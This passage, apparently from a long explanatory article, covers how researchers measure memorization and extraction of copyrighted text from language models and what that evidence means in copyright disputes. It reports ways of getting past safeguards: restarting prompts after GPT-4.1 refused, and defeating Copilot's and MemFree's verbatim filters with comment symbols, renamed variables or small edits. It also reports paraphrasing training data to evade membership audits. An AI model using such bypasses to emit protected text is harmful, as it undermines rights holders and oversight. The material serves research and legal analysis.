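| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The table uses the study's detailed results. The study's headline figures for the Harry Potter book are slightly higher, at 95.8%, 76.8%, 70.3% and 4.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both in the public domain. Most other combinations of model and book yielded less than 10%.

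A small percentage of a book can be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which is about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 4% of the Harry Potter book, but this included a near-verbatim passage of 821 words. The longest passage from Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9,070 words. In a dispute over an output, the length of the longest passage may matter more than the share of the book reproduced.

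The researchers also tested *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models got past the opening snippet, as we would expect if the successes with other books came from memorization. This is only one control book, but even without it, matches thousands of words long would be very hard to explain as guessing.

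Extracting the Harry Potter book cost about $120 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $8 with Grok 3 and $2.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 cost $1.37, but it refused to continue after the first chapter. Buying the book would be cheaper than using Claude, and pirating it would be easier than using any of the models. These costs are more relevant to how likely ordinary users are to see copyrighted text than to whether the models had memorized the book.

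The scores are a poor basis for ranking the four models. The researchers chose different settings for each model to extract as much text as possible, and they generally report a single run for each book. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the amount they recovered changed considerably when they adjusted the settings that discourage repetition. The results also apply only to the versions tested. By late November 2025, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat app. On December 9, when the companies' 90-day response period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Later models have different weights and safeguards, so they need separate tests.

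### When extraction fails

*The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel in Books3, was one of the 13 books. All four systems failed on it at the opening snippet, as they did on the control novel. Unlike the control, it could have been in the training data, but as with *Sandman Slim*, the failure does not show whether the models had memorized any of it.

Changing the prompt can reveal much more memorized text. With a 50-token prefix, Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 12.5% for Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. When Cooper and colleagues lengthened the prefix to 800 tokens, coverage rose to nearly 80%. The weights were the same in both tests, so testing only the 50-token prefix would have missed most of the memorized text. Longer prefixes did not raise coverage for every book, and the gains eventually leveled off, so the added context alone does not explain the increase.

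Refusals also hide memorized text. In the main experiments, GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues recovered more of the books when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter. A refusal is evidence that a safeguard worked on that occasion, not evidence about what the weights contain.

Failed extraction attempts still put an upper limit on the chance that a given prompt produces a passage. If a tester samples 1,000 continuations from one prompt and none matches the passage, solving the attempts formula for p puts that chance below about 0.3% per attempt, with 95% confidence. A developer could use this to show that a particular kind of request rarely produces a protected text. The limit applies only to that prompt, decoding procedure and definition of a match. Passage B would pass the same check for exact copies, even though greedy decoding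 could produce all but five of its tokens on the first try.

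## Telling memorization apart from predictable text

A model can reproduce a passage from its training data without having memorized it, either because the prompt contained the passage or because the passage was easy to guess. Researchers can check for both by running the same procedure on text the model cannot have memorized and seeing whether the model does just as well.

In an extreme case, the prompt supplies the answer. Cooper and colleagues, in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, told the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat the first 50 tokens of a Wikipedia entry word for word. The model succeeded on 70.1% of 3,000 entries from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 entries written after its training cutoff, so the matches are no evidence of memorization.

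Adversarial compression, which Avi Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the same problem in a less obvious form. A program searches for any string of tokens, even a nonsensical one, that makes the model output a target sentence. If the string is shorter than the sentence, the method counts the sentence as memorized, on the theory that the rest must have come from the weights.

Cooper and colleagues tested this method on Llama 2 13B with the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token sentence. They then tested a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after Meta had trained the model. The search found a 22-token prompt for that 23-token sentence, and because the prompt was shorter than the sentence, the method counted the remark as memorized too.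 The Brunson prompt was mostly gibberish, but it included "allowed", "worst" and "possible scenario", which all appear in the quotation. The method doesn't prevent the search from using words from the target sentence in the prompt.

The Brunson result is a little weaker than it looks. Cooper and colleagues found that the published code often reported success when the model did not produce the target, so they substituted a looser criterion, a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9 per token. At 0.9, the model would produce a 23-token sentence in full only about 9% of the time. The experiment shows that passing this test is not enough to establish that Llama 2 had memorized Gretzky's line, but the model may still have memorized it, since the line is very famous.

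### Comparing a passage with matched controls

Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of check into a statistical test with a known false-positive rate. It works as follows:

1. Choose the passages to test, and choose controls that come from the same kind of source and have the same format and length, but that cannot have been in the training data.
2. Score every passage and every control with the same procedure, for example by computing the generation probability of a 50-token suffix after its true prefix.
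3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate before looking at the scores, and use the control scores to set a threshold. With 99 controls and a rate of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score.
4. Call a passage memorized only if it scores above the threshold. A tie does not count.

The same test can be expressed as a p-value for each passage, where N is the number of controls:

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1)

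If two of 99 controls score at least as high as the passage, p is 3/100. This is because a passage the model had never seen would be like one more control, equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it would rank in the top three only 3% of the time. The numerator is 3 instead of 2 because it counts the passage itself. Otherwise, a passage that scored higher than all 99 controls would get a p-value of zero, which no finite set of controls can justify.

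Statisticians call this a conformal test. It assumes only that an unseen passage and the controls are interchangeable, so it requires no theory of how language models assign probabilities. It also needs no special rule for the "repeat after me" prompt. Since 70.6% of the controls succeed, a passage the chatbot repeats correctly gets a p-value of about 0.71, which is not evidence of memorization.

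A p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance the model never memorized the passage, because that chance also depends on how common memorization is among the passages tested. The error rate also applies to each passage separately, so an expert who tests 10,000 passages from a novel at a 1% false-positive rate should expect about 100 false positives even if the model has never seen the book.

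Passages B and C show why the number of controls matters. B has a generation probability of about 9 × 10⁻¹³ and C about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, so B is about 14 orders of magnitude more likely. But with C as the only control, the smallest possible p-value is (1 + 0)/(1 + 1), or 0.5. One control can't show how much unseen passages vary. An unseen passage whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of 0.57 would match B's probability, and legal boilerplate might well do that. To claim a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a researcher would need at least 999 controls.

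### How long a match has to be

Extraction usually means a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Longer matches are harder to produce by guessing because each extra token is another chance to be wrong. If a model predicts some ordinary prose with a probability of 0.6 per token, it will guess ten tokens in a row about 0.6% of the time, but 50 in a row only about once in 120 billion attempts.

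Cooper and colleagues tested the convention on the base version of OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 training passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023 and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model a 50-token prefix from each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the suffix exactly.

| Suffix length | Passages in the training data | False-positive rate from the controls |
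|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At 10 tokens, the false-positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate. A researcher who tested only the training passages would have attributed every match to memorization, although the false-positive rate doesn't identify which matches were lucky guesses. At 50 tokens, lucky guesses almost disappear. Only one of the 5,000 controls matched, which gives a false-positive rate of (1 + 1)/5,001, or 0.04%, and that control contained text that was in the training data.

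Short suffixes produce more matches, but each match is weaker evidence of memorization. When the researchers used generation probabilities and set the false-positive rate at about 0.1%, memorization accounted for 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes and 1.06% of the 10-token ones. Ten ordinary tokens are so easy to guess that a suffix of that length needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a 50-token suffix needed a probability of only about one in 112,000.

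Some researchers, including Morris and colleagues, have argued that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization because models can complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that some of that text may have near-duplicates in the training data, as one of their own controls did. Even when it doesn't, successful guesses on the controls raise the test's threshold, so the test already accounts for them.

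Fifty tokens is only a rule of thumb. A model that can count will correctly continue a list of consecutive numbers for much longer than that, and a memorized phone number is much shorter. Matched controls can handle both cases, because the model would score just as high on other such lists and very low on other phone numbers.

### Setting a threshold for one book

The conformal test suits questions about a large collection, such as how much of Wikipedia a model has memorized. A lawsuit is more likely to be about one book. The passages of a book are not random draws from a larger population, so there is no false-positive rate to estimate. A researcher can still compare the book with one the model cannot have seen.

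Cooper and colleagues did this for Llama 3.1 70B with four books from Books3. They paired each book with a control, a book the same author published after the model's training cutoff. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. They scored every overlapping 50-token suffix in both books, and counted a passage of the older book as memorized only if it scored higher than every passage in the newer one.

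They first removed quotations from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had surely seen many times, and leaving those quotations in would have set the threshold far too high. After this cleaning, the thresholds for the four pairs ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, which over 50 tokens are geometric means of about 0.29 and 0.38 per token. Passage C, at 0.3, is therefore about as predictable as the most predictable original prose in some of these control books. Passage B's probability is nearly nine orders of magnitude above the highest threshold.

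The earlier figure of 68.5% for *The Da Vinci Code* comes from this comparison. By the same standard, the model had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage from the fourth book, Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, beat the control, which is effectively no evidence of memorization.

The exact percentages are uncertain because a different control book could have given a different maximum, but the main finding does not depend on the exact threshold. When the researchers raised each threshold 100,000-fold, the three figures fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%. A more awkward problem is that they removed quotations from the control books but not from the books under test. If *The Da Vinci Code* quotes something famous, the quotation counts toward the 68.5%, although Dan Brown has no claim to it.

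### Memorized, extractable, or both

A passage can beat its controls and still be far too improbable for any user to see. Cooper and colleagues therefore define a passage as *extractably memorized* only if it meets two requirements:

- The passage is memorized, meaning that its score is above the threshold set by matched controls.
- The passage is realistically reproducible, meaning that a fixed procedure would generate it within a stated query budget with a stated high probability, such as 95%.

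Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word within 100,000 queries per passage, so most of the 68.5% meets only the first requirement.

Passage A meets both requirements, assuming that unseen prose generally scores like C. Passage B is memorized but not extractable word for word, though it becomes extractable if five substitutions are allowed. If a chatbot repeats a Wikipedia entry on request, the entry is easy to reproduce, but the repetition isn't evidence that the model memorized it.

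The second requirement could matter a great deal in court. Lemley and Cooper expect judges to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, which would exclude most of what the model has memorized of *The Da Vinci Code*. Both also worked on the study that proposed the definition. Lemley has represented AI companies, but was no longer working for them as of July 2026.

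### When good controls are hard to find

A control that was in the training data tends to score high and raise the threshold, so contamination makes the test miss memorized passages but does not create false claims of memorization. Removing contaminated text from the controls lowers the threshold again, but someone has to decide what to remove. Cooper and colleagues removed only quotations that they could trace to older sources on the web. An expert paid by one side might remove text on weaker evidence.

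Sometimes no close match exists. Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, are almost certainly in every large model's training data, and there are no newer ones to compare them with. A researcher could use recent detective fiction by other authors instead, but would have to say that the comparison is loose. The researcher could also apply the strictest threshold found for any book to all the books.

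A difference in publication date can also make a control text a poor match. A 2024 Wikipedia entry may contain many names and events that nobody had written about before, making it harder to predict than a 2022 entry even for a model that had seen neither. The controls would then score too low, and the test would flag too many of the older entries. Using books by the same author or from the same series reduces this problem but cannot remove it, since a sequel has new characters too.

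A passage that fails the test may still be in the weights. The test limits false positives but does not estimate how many memorized passages it misses. The earlier experiment with *Beloved* showed that a longer prefix can reveal much memorized text that a 50-token prefix does not. A developer therefore could not use the result for *Killer Instinct* to prove that the model contains none of that book.

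### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

Controls are central to an argument about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), a contested paper that plaintiffs have asked Cooper about. The paper reports that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 can reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books, and that the longest run of exact text was more than 460 words. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on fiction, gave it detailed plot summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and asked it to write the full passages. They reasoned that if a model returned exact text, it must have memorized that text during its original training.

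Nobody seems to dispute the long runs. Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of memorized text. The disagreement is about the 85–90% figure. To get it, Liu and colleagues generated 100 outputs for each passage and found every run of five or more consecutive words that also appeared anywhere in the book. They discarded runs that repeated the prompt, then calculated the share of the book's words that at least one remaining run covered.

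Cooper first objects that five words is far too short. In his made-up example, a novel contains the phrase "two cups on the table" and the model happens to write it in a different scene. Those five words then count as memorized everywhere they occur in the novel. With 100 outputs per passage, the model produces about 100 times as much text as the book contains, so it has many chances to match ordinary phrases. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, reported coverage was between 20% and 51% although no single output copied more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was supposed to write.

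The current version of the paper does not cite Cooper's note, but it adds analyses, missing from the March version, that bear on his objections. One breaks down coverage by the length of the matching run. The table shows four of the books with the most long runs, followed by the averages for models fine-tuned on a different author and on the same author. The last two figures in the right-hand column are estimates, calculated by multiplying average coverage by the share that came from long runs.

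| Book and model | Coverage by runs of 5 or more words | Share of book in runs of 50 or more words |
|---|---|---|
| *Coraline*, GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *Twilight*, GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
| *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| Average, different author | 48.5% | about 2.7% |
| Average, same author | 35.2% | about 0.6% |

More than two-thirds of *Coraline* appeared in runs well above the 37-word convention, which is very strong evidence of memorization. For the average book, though, most of the coverage came from runs of five to nine words, and Cooper considers matches that short unreliable.

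The next objection is that the summaries may leak the text. Suppose a book contains the sentence "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and the summary mentions that Frodo and his companion Sam decided to go down to the marsh. A capable model could easily write the original sentence from that summary without having seen the book. Discarding runs that repeat five consecutive words of the prompt would not catch this, because the summary and the sentence share only four consecutive words.

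Liu and colleagues tested whether the overlap between a summary and its passage predicted how much the model copied. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, all the correlations were within 0.09 of zero. Coverage was higher for more popular books, with a rank correlation of 0.70 with the number of ratings on Goodreads. Memorization would explain this pattern better than leakage from the summaries would, because popular books appear more often online. But the overlap test used only the longest copied run for each passage, whereas Cooper's concern is about the many short ones. The three models also covered largely the same words in the same books, which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared training data. However, leakage could also produce this agreement, because all three models received the same summaries.

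Cooper adds that the study lacked a control group of books the models had never seen, which could have tested for both problems. Liu and colleagues did fine-tune the models on synthetic stories instead of real fiction as a comparison. GPT-4o then produced no long runs from *The Handmaid's Tale*, which they took as evidence that the writing task alone does not cause extraction. But its five-word coverage of the novel was still 19.4%, compared with 6.3% before any fine-tuning, and the other two models' coverage was 28.2% and 20.3%. Cooper argues that if 19.4% is negligible in a control, it can't also mean that a model memorized a fifth of a book in the main experiment. The abstract on the ICML website still describes the synthetic result as "near-zero extraction", but the current version of the paper has dropped that phrase. The comparison also changed only the fine-tuning data, and *The Handmaid's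 Tale* was very probably in the models' original training data.

The current version of the paper adds a closer approximation to a control. It compares what the models wrote for one book with an unrelated book and measures how much of the unrelated book is covered. The average was 11.1%, nearly a third of the 35.2% average in the main same-author experiment. So a substantial part of the average coverage is probably coincidence, though far from all of it. This control cannot detect leakage from the summaries, because they did not contain the names or events of the unrelated book.

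Cooper also points out that the paper does not report its costs. He estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 for each of the 81 books. Most books yielded only scattered fragments, which a reader could put in order only with a copy of the book. The researchers also needed the book to write the summaries. This weakens the paper's suggestion that the output could replace the original for readers, a question of market harm covered in the legal analysis below, but it does not affect whether the text is in the weights.

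The most useful missing experiment would run the whole procedure, including the summaries, on several novels published after the models' training data ended. If coverage of those novels were around 11%, leakage would be a minor problem and most of the average coverage would reflect memorization. If it were around 35%, the five-word figures would provide almost no evidence of memorization, and only the long runs would count.

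## Membership inference as proof that a text was in the training data

A passage that scores far above well-matched controls was almost certainly in the training data in some form, because a model cannot memorize text it was not trained on. Most training text leaves a much weaker trace, but its author may still want to prove that a developer used it. Membership inference is meant to detect that trace.

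Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, tried it on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, including some trained on hospital records, where merely being in the data can reveal something private. Researchers now usually describe the test as a game:

1. A challenger trains a model on a dataset and flips a coin.
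2. On heads, the challenger picks a text from the dataset. On tails, the challenger picks a similar text that the dataset does not contain.
3. The attacker receives the text and access to the model, and answers "in" or "out".

A developer can play both roles to check its own model before release. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) concerns the harder case where an outsider makes the accusation and the developer wants to rebut it.

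### Loss thresholds and likelihood ratios

The simplest attack classifies a text as "in" the training data if the model's loss on it, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 correctly classifies passages A, B and C, which have losses of 0.11, 0.56 and 1.20. But loss also depends on how predictable a text is, so the same threshold would classify a difficult poem as "out" even if it was in the data.

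The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for difficulty by comparing models that trained on the text with models that did not, as counterfactual memorization does. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, describe how it works:

1. Train many reference models on random subsets of similar data, so that about half of them train on the text.
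2. Compute every reference model's loss on the text. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the rest.
3. Compute the target model's loss on the text, and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.

Suppose the "in" losses average 2.9 and the "out" losses 3.1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the target's loss is 2.95. The ratio is then about 2.7, which is how many times as likely this loss is if the target trained on the text as if it did not. The loss threshold of 0.8 would have classified the text as "out", because every model has a high loss on it.

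### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers often summarize an attack by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that produce far too many false accusations.

Suppose a publisher has 100,000 articles, a developer trained a model on 1,000 of them, and a membership inference test is right 70% of the time, both for articles that were used and for those that were not. The test would flag 700 of the articles that were used and 29,700 of those that were not, so nearly 98% of the flagged articles would not have been in the training data.

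A stricter threshold helps only if false positives fall much faster than true positives. If 1,000 articles were used in training and 99,000 were not, a test that catches 4% of the used articles and wrongly flags 1% of the others flags 40 articles correctly and 990 wrongly. If it wrongly flags only 0.01% of the others, it makes about 10 false accusations, so about four in five flagged articles were used, although the test still misses 96% of the used articles.

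Dividing an attack's true-positive rate by its false-positive rate gives the factor by which a positive result should multiply the odds that a text was in the data. In the three versions of the example, the factors are 2.3, 4 and 400. An attack's most informative score is therefore its true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

### The strongest results on language models

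Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on as many as 50 million web documents each. When models were trained on their data once, as is common in large training runs, and the amount of data suited the model's size, LiRA's highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was 0.553. Each attack used 128 reference models, and doubling them to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. Training a 140-million-parameter model on the same data ten times raised its AUC to 0.797.

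Even LiRA's most confident answers were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it scored highest for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were in the training data and 287 were not. The model had trained on a random half of the pool, so a place in the top 1,000 raised the odds that a text was in the training data only from even to about 2.5 to 1. Many answers could also flip if the model read its data in a different random order.

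None of the 713 texts was realistically extractable, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An extraction test and a membership test can therefore give opposite results for the same text and model.

Other attacks need fewer reference models and therefore less compute. The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA) measures how much better the target model predicts a text than the reference models do, then counts how many other texts show a smaller improvement. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) replaces the count with an average log-ratio, which separates texts that would have the same count.

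Tao and Shokri tested both attacks, with four reference models, on GPT-2 models trained on 120,000 news articles. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, InfoRMIA identified 12.0% of the training texts and RMIA at most 1.6%, although their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.878 and 0.877. A positive result from InfoRMIA multiplied the odds that a text was in the training data by 120, which is real evidence. But Hayes and colleagues' largest training set had about 50 million texts, and a single text probably changes the weights much less in a set of that size.

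Hayes and colleagues found that LiRA beats RMIA when there are many reference models, but Tao and Shokri reply that the version of RMIA they tested departs from the original. Both teams found that RMIA does better than LiRA with only a few reference models. The dispute matters little for large models, because neither attack reached an AUC of 0.7 when Hayes and colleagues compared them.

The ideal reference model would be identical to the target except that it was not trained on the disputed text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to building one in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in the official data order. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. They used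 the official model as the reference.

Training on a document just once left a measurable trace. The inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of the 4,832 pairs that were new to the model, and the AUC was 0.767. Yet at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If one in 500 candidate documents were in the training data, fewer than 1% of those the test flagged would actually be in it.

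The results depended heavily on the kind of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52.0% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. It did better on papers that were repeated, catching 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These rates are rough because each comes from about 100 pairs.

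Training on many documents is much easier to detect than training on one. Banaei and colleagues calculate that, with the near-perfect reference model, 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. With an earlier published version of the model as the reference, reaching the same detection rate takes 87 pairs.

### The false-positive rate nobody can measure

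Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, argue that membership inference tests cannot convince a judge that a developer used a particular text. The accuser has to show that the test would be unlikely to flag the text if the developer had left it out. Measuring that would require retraining the model many times without the text. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and they could not afford the retraining even if they did.

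Accusers therefore measure false positives on other texts instead, usually ones published after the model's training cutoff. The difference in dates may then produce the whole result, and it can also spoil matched controls. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) points to "blind" methods that never query the model and still beat published attacks on the same benchmarks. If all of a benchmark's training texts date from before 2017 and all its other texts from after 2023, a program can sort them by the events they mention.

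Membership inference attacks lose most of their apparent success when the training and non-training texts are carefully matched. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on the OLMo 2 models, using texts matched by quality, date and vocabulary wherever possible. The best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the texts changed some AUCs by as much as 0.42.

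Matching does not fully answer Zhang and colleagues, because the false positive rate on other texts may differ from the rate on the disputed one. In their example, a model that never saw the disputed text has a loss of 0 on it in half of all possible training runs and 1 in the rest, while its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would flag none of the other unseen texts, but would wrongly flag the disputed one in half of the runs.

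The same objection applies to the conformal test described earlier, whose error rate is an average over passages like the one in question. But the passage in the example has a probability nine orders of magnitude above that of every control, and it would have to be extremely unusual to reach that without the model having seen it.

Another proposal compares a published text with alternatives that the author could have published but did not, such as earlier drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and might equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia use the name. A fair comparison would require rewriting all those pages to say "Leo Osborne" and retraining the model. They also discount the evidence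 of authors who sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could summarize their books, since the model could have learned enough from other web pages.

Banaei and colleagues measured a similar effect. Scientific papers that they never inserted into the training data became more probable because the model had trained on other papers. Log-probability per token rose by an average of 0.042, more than the 0.023 gained from inserting the paper itself. When they compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the collection test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

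When the developer cooperates, it is too strong to say that membership inference cannot prove a text was in the training data. Banaei and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced their reference model with another official run that had read the same data in a different order. But anyone with that data could search it for the disputed text instead.

### Planted strings, watermarks and long extractions

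Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. The first is a random string that the author plants before publication, such as a nine-digit number hidden in a web page's code. Afterward, the author ranks the real number against the alternatives, as the exposure score does. If it ranks in the top 1%, the false-positive rate is 1%. This requires no retraining, because the author knows how the number was chosen and nobody is likely to quote it elsewhere.

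Hidden strings can't help with a novel that is already in print, because the author has to plant them before publication. A developer may also strip them out, and a string that the model is trained on only once may leave too faint a trace to detect.

An author can also watermark a text by using a secret random key to favor certain words. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same slight preference, which a statistical test can detect in the model's output. Zhang and colleagues cite high-confidence detection when watermarked text made up only 5% of the training text. A company could easily exceed that share when it fine-tunes a model on a few sources, but a single author's text will make up far less than 5% of a frontier model's data.

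Extracting a long passage is the only one of these proofs that works for texts already in circulation. Zhang and colleagues estimate its false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If a thousand prompts each had a trillion equally plausible continuations, the chance of producing the right one by luck would be about one in a billion. Real continuations are not equally plausible, so the matched controls that Cooper and colleagues use are a sounder basis for estimating the rate.

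Extraction can show that a text was in the training data, but not that the developer used the author's own copy. Cooper and colleagues count a near-duplicate as the same text, because the model learns the same words from a mirror site as from the original. A publisher checking whether a crawler ignored the publisher's instructions needs to tell these sources apart, and could do so by planting a string that appears only on its own site.

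### Training on a paraphrase

A developer who expected to be accused of training on certain texts could rewrite them first. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*. They used Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, and documents from five sources that included Wikipedia and scientific papers. Their program, SAGE, kept headings, citations and code unchanged and had another language model write three versions of each prose section. It then chose the version that best kept the meaning while changing the wording. A harsher variant, SAGE-R, also removed the document's structure and its names, numbers and dates.

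They fine-tuned separate models on the original, SAGE and SAGE-R texts, and ran the attacks using the original wording. These are averages across the five sources, for fine-tuning that adjusted only a small set of added weights. The ratio attack, the strongest tested, compares the target with one reference model.

| Training text | Average AUC of eight attacks | AUC of the ratio attack | True-positive rate of the ratio attack at 1% false positives |
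|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.68 | 0.88 | 17.2% |
| SAGE | 0.58 | 0.71 | 5.8% |
| SAGE-R | 0.53 | 0.60 | 2.4% |

To check whether the models had retained the content, Ertan and colleagues had three other language models grade their answers to 325 questions. The average score was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals, 52.8 with SAGE and 49.1 with SAGE-R. These scores are weaker evidence than the attack results, because training on the original texts raised the average by less than two points, which means the grading barely detected any learning. On posts from the forum Hacker News, the SAGE-R model scored below the model that had not been fine-tuned.

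The attacks still had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 on the paraphrased versions when the researchers fine-tuned all of the model's weights. A model that trained only on a paraphrase never saw the original wording, so "out" is arguably the right answer to whether that wording was in the training data. But that answer is little help to the copyright owner, since the developer had to copy the original to paraphrase it.

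### When the law needs to know what was in the data

A copyright plaintiff in the United States has to prove copying in fact, meaning that the defendant took from the work instead of independently producing something similar. Plaintiffs without direct evidence usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the similarities suggest copying. If the developer's training data contained the work, the developer had access to it and made at least one copy. The plaintiff would still have to answer a fair use defense, and to prove substantial similarity if the complaint is about outputs.

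Whether a text was in the training data can matter even if the model never outputs any of it. A license may allow a company to show articles in search results but not to train on them. In the European Union, copyright law allows commercial text mining unless the rights holder has opted out, so a publisher that opted out needs to know whether the developer complied.

A membership test is poor evidence in all of these disputes. Under *Daubert*, the Supreme Court's 1993 decision on scientific testimony, federal judges may consider a method's known or potential error rate, and Zhang and colleagues say the accuser cannot supply one. Rezaei and Liu found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) that attacks on earlier kinds of models often flagged unseen texts or images that resembled training examples. They pointed out that a developer could discredit the accuser's expert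 by showing the same errors in court.

Searching the training data is usually better than membership inference. Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for overlaps of at least 40 words with their candidate documents, and found 156 documents to remove. A court can order a similar search during discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant evidence. Ertan and colleagues note that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which held that training on books was fair use, relied on company documents and admissions, not on technical analysis of the model. The judge refused to excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and a membership test could not have shown where those copies came from.

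Public disclosure is less precise. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary describes the main sources rather than listing every work. An author may learn that the developer used a collection of books without learning which books it contains.

Discovery has limits too. The developer may have deleted the data or may be outside the court's jurisdiction, and a search for exact wording will miss a paraphrase. Plaintiffs also need a basis for their claim before they can demand the data, though it only has to be plausible. A publisher could use a collection-level test to establish that basis if it has dozens of articles it suspects were used in training and comparable ones it never put online.

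## Detecting paraphrase and non-literal copying

A search for exact wording misses paraphrases, and a filter that blocks exact copies lets them through. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) showed how little such a filter can achieve. They built one, called MemFree decoding, for GPT-Neo, a family of open models with public training data. Before the model added a token, the filter checked whether it would complete a ten-token sequence that appeared at least ten times in the training data. If so, the model had to choose a different token.

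A model that has memorized Passage A could get it past this filter by changing only every tenth token. The result would match the original at 45 of 50 positions, so an extraction test that allows five edits would still count it. The GPT-Neo models did much the same, with misspellings, altered spacing or punctuation, and swaps such as "&" for "and".

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a filter that blocked suggestions overlapping with public code by about 150 characters. When Ippolito and colleagues typed the opening of a well-known function from the game *Quake*, the filter stopped Copilot from completing it. But when they put a comment symbol in front of each line, or gave the variables French names, Copilot completed the function.

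### Overlap scores

The simplest way to catch altered copies is to measure how many words two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the original. Some versions also take the length of the output into account. A stricter score, the longest common substring, requires the matching words to be consecutive in both texts.

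Suppose a novel contains the sentence "Mara hid the brass key under the third stair, and by morning the river had taken the house." Here are four sentences that a model might write:

- **Edited copy:** "Mara hid the brass key beneath the third stair, and by dawn the river had taken the house."
- **Paraphrase:** "Before the flood swept her home away that night, Mara tucked a key made of brass beneath the staircase's third step."
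- **Jonah:** "Jonah hid the letter under the floorboards, and by morning the soldiers had taken the village."
- **Ellen:** "Ellen slipped the spare key behind the clock, and that night the flood carried off the cottage."

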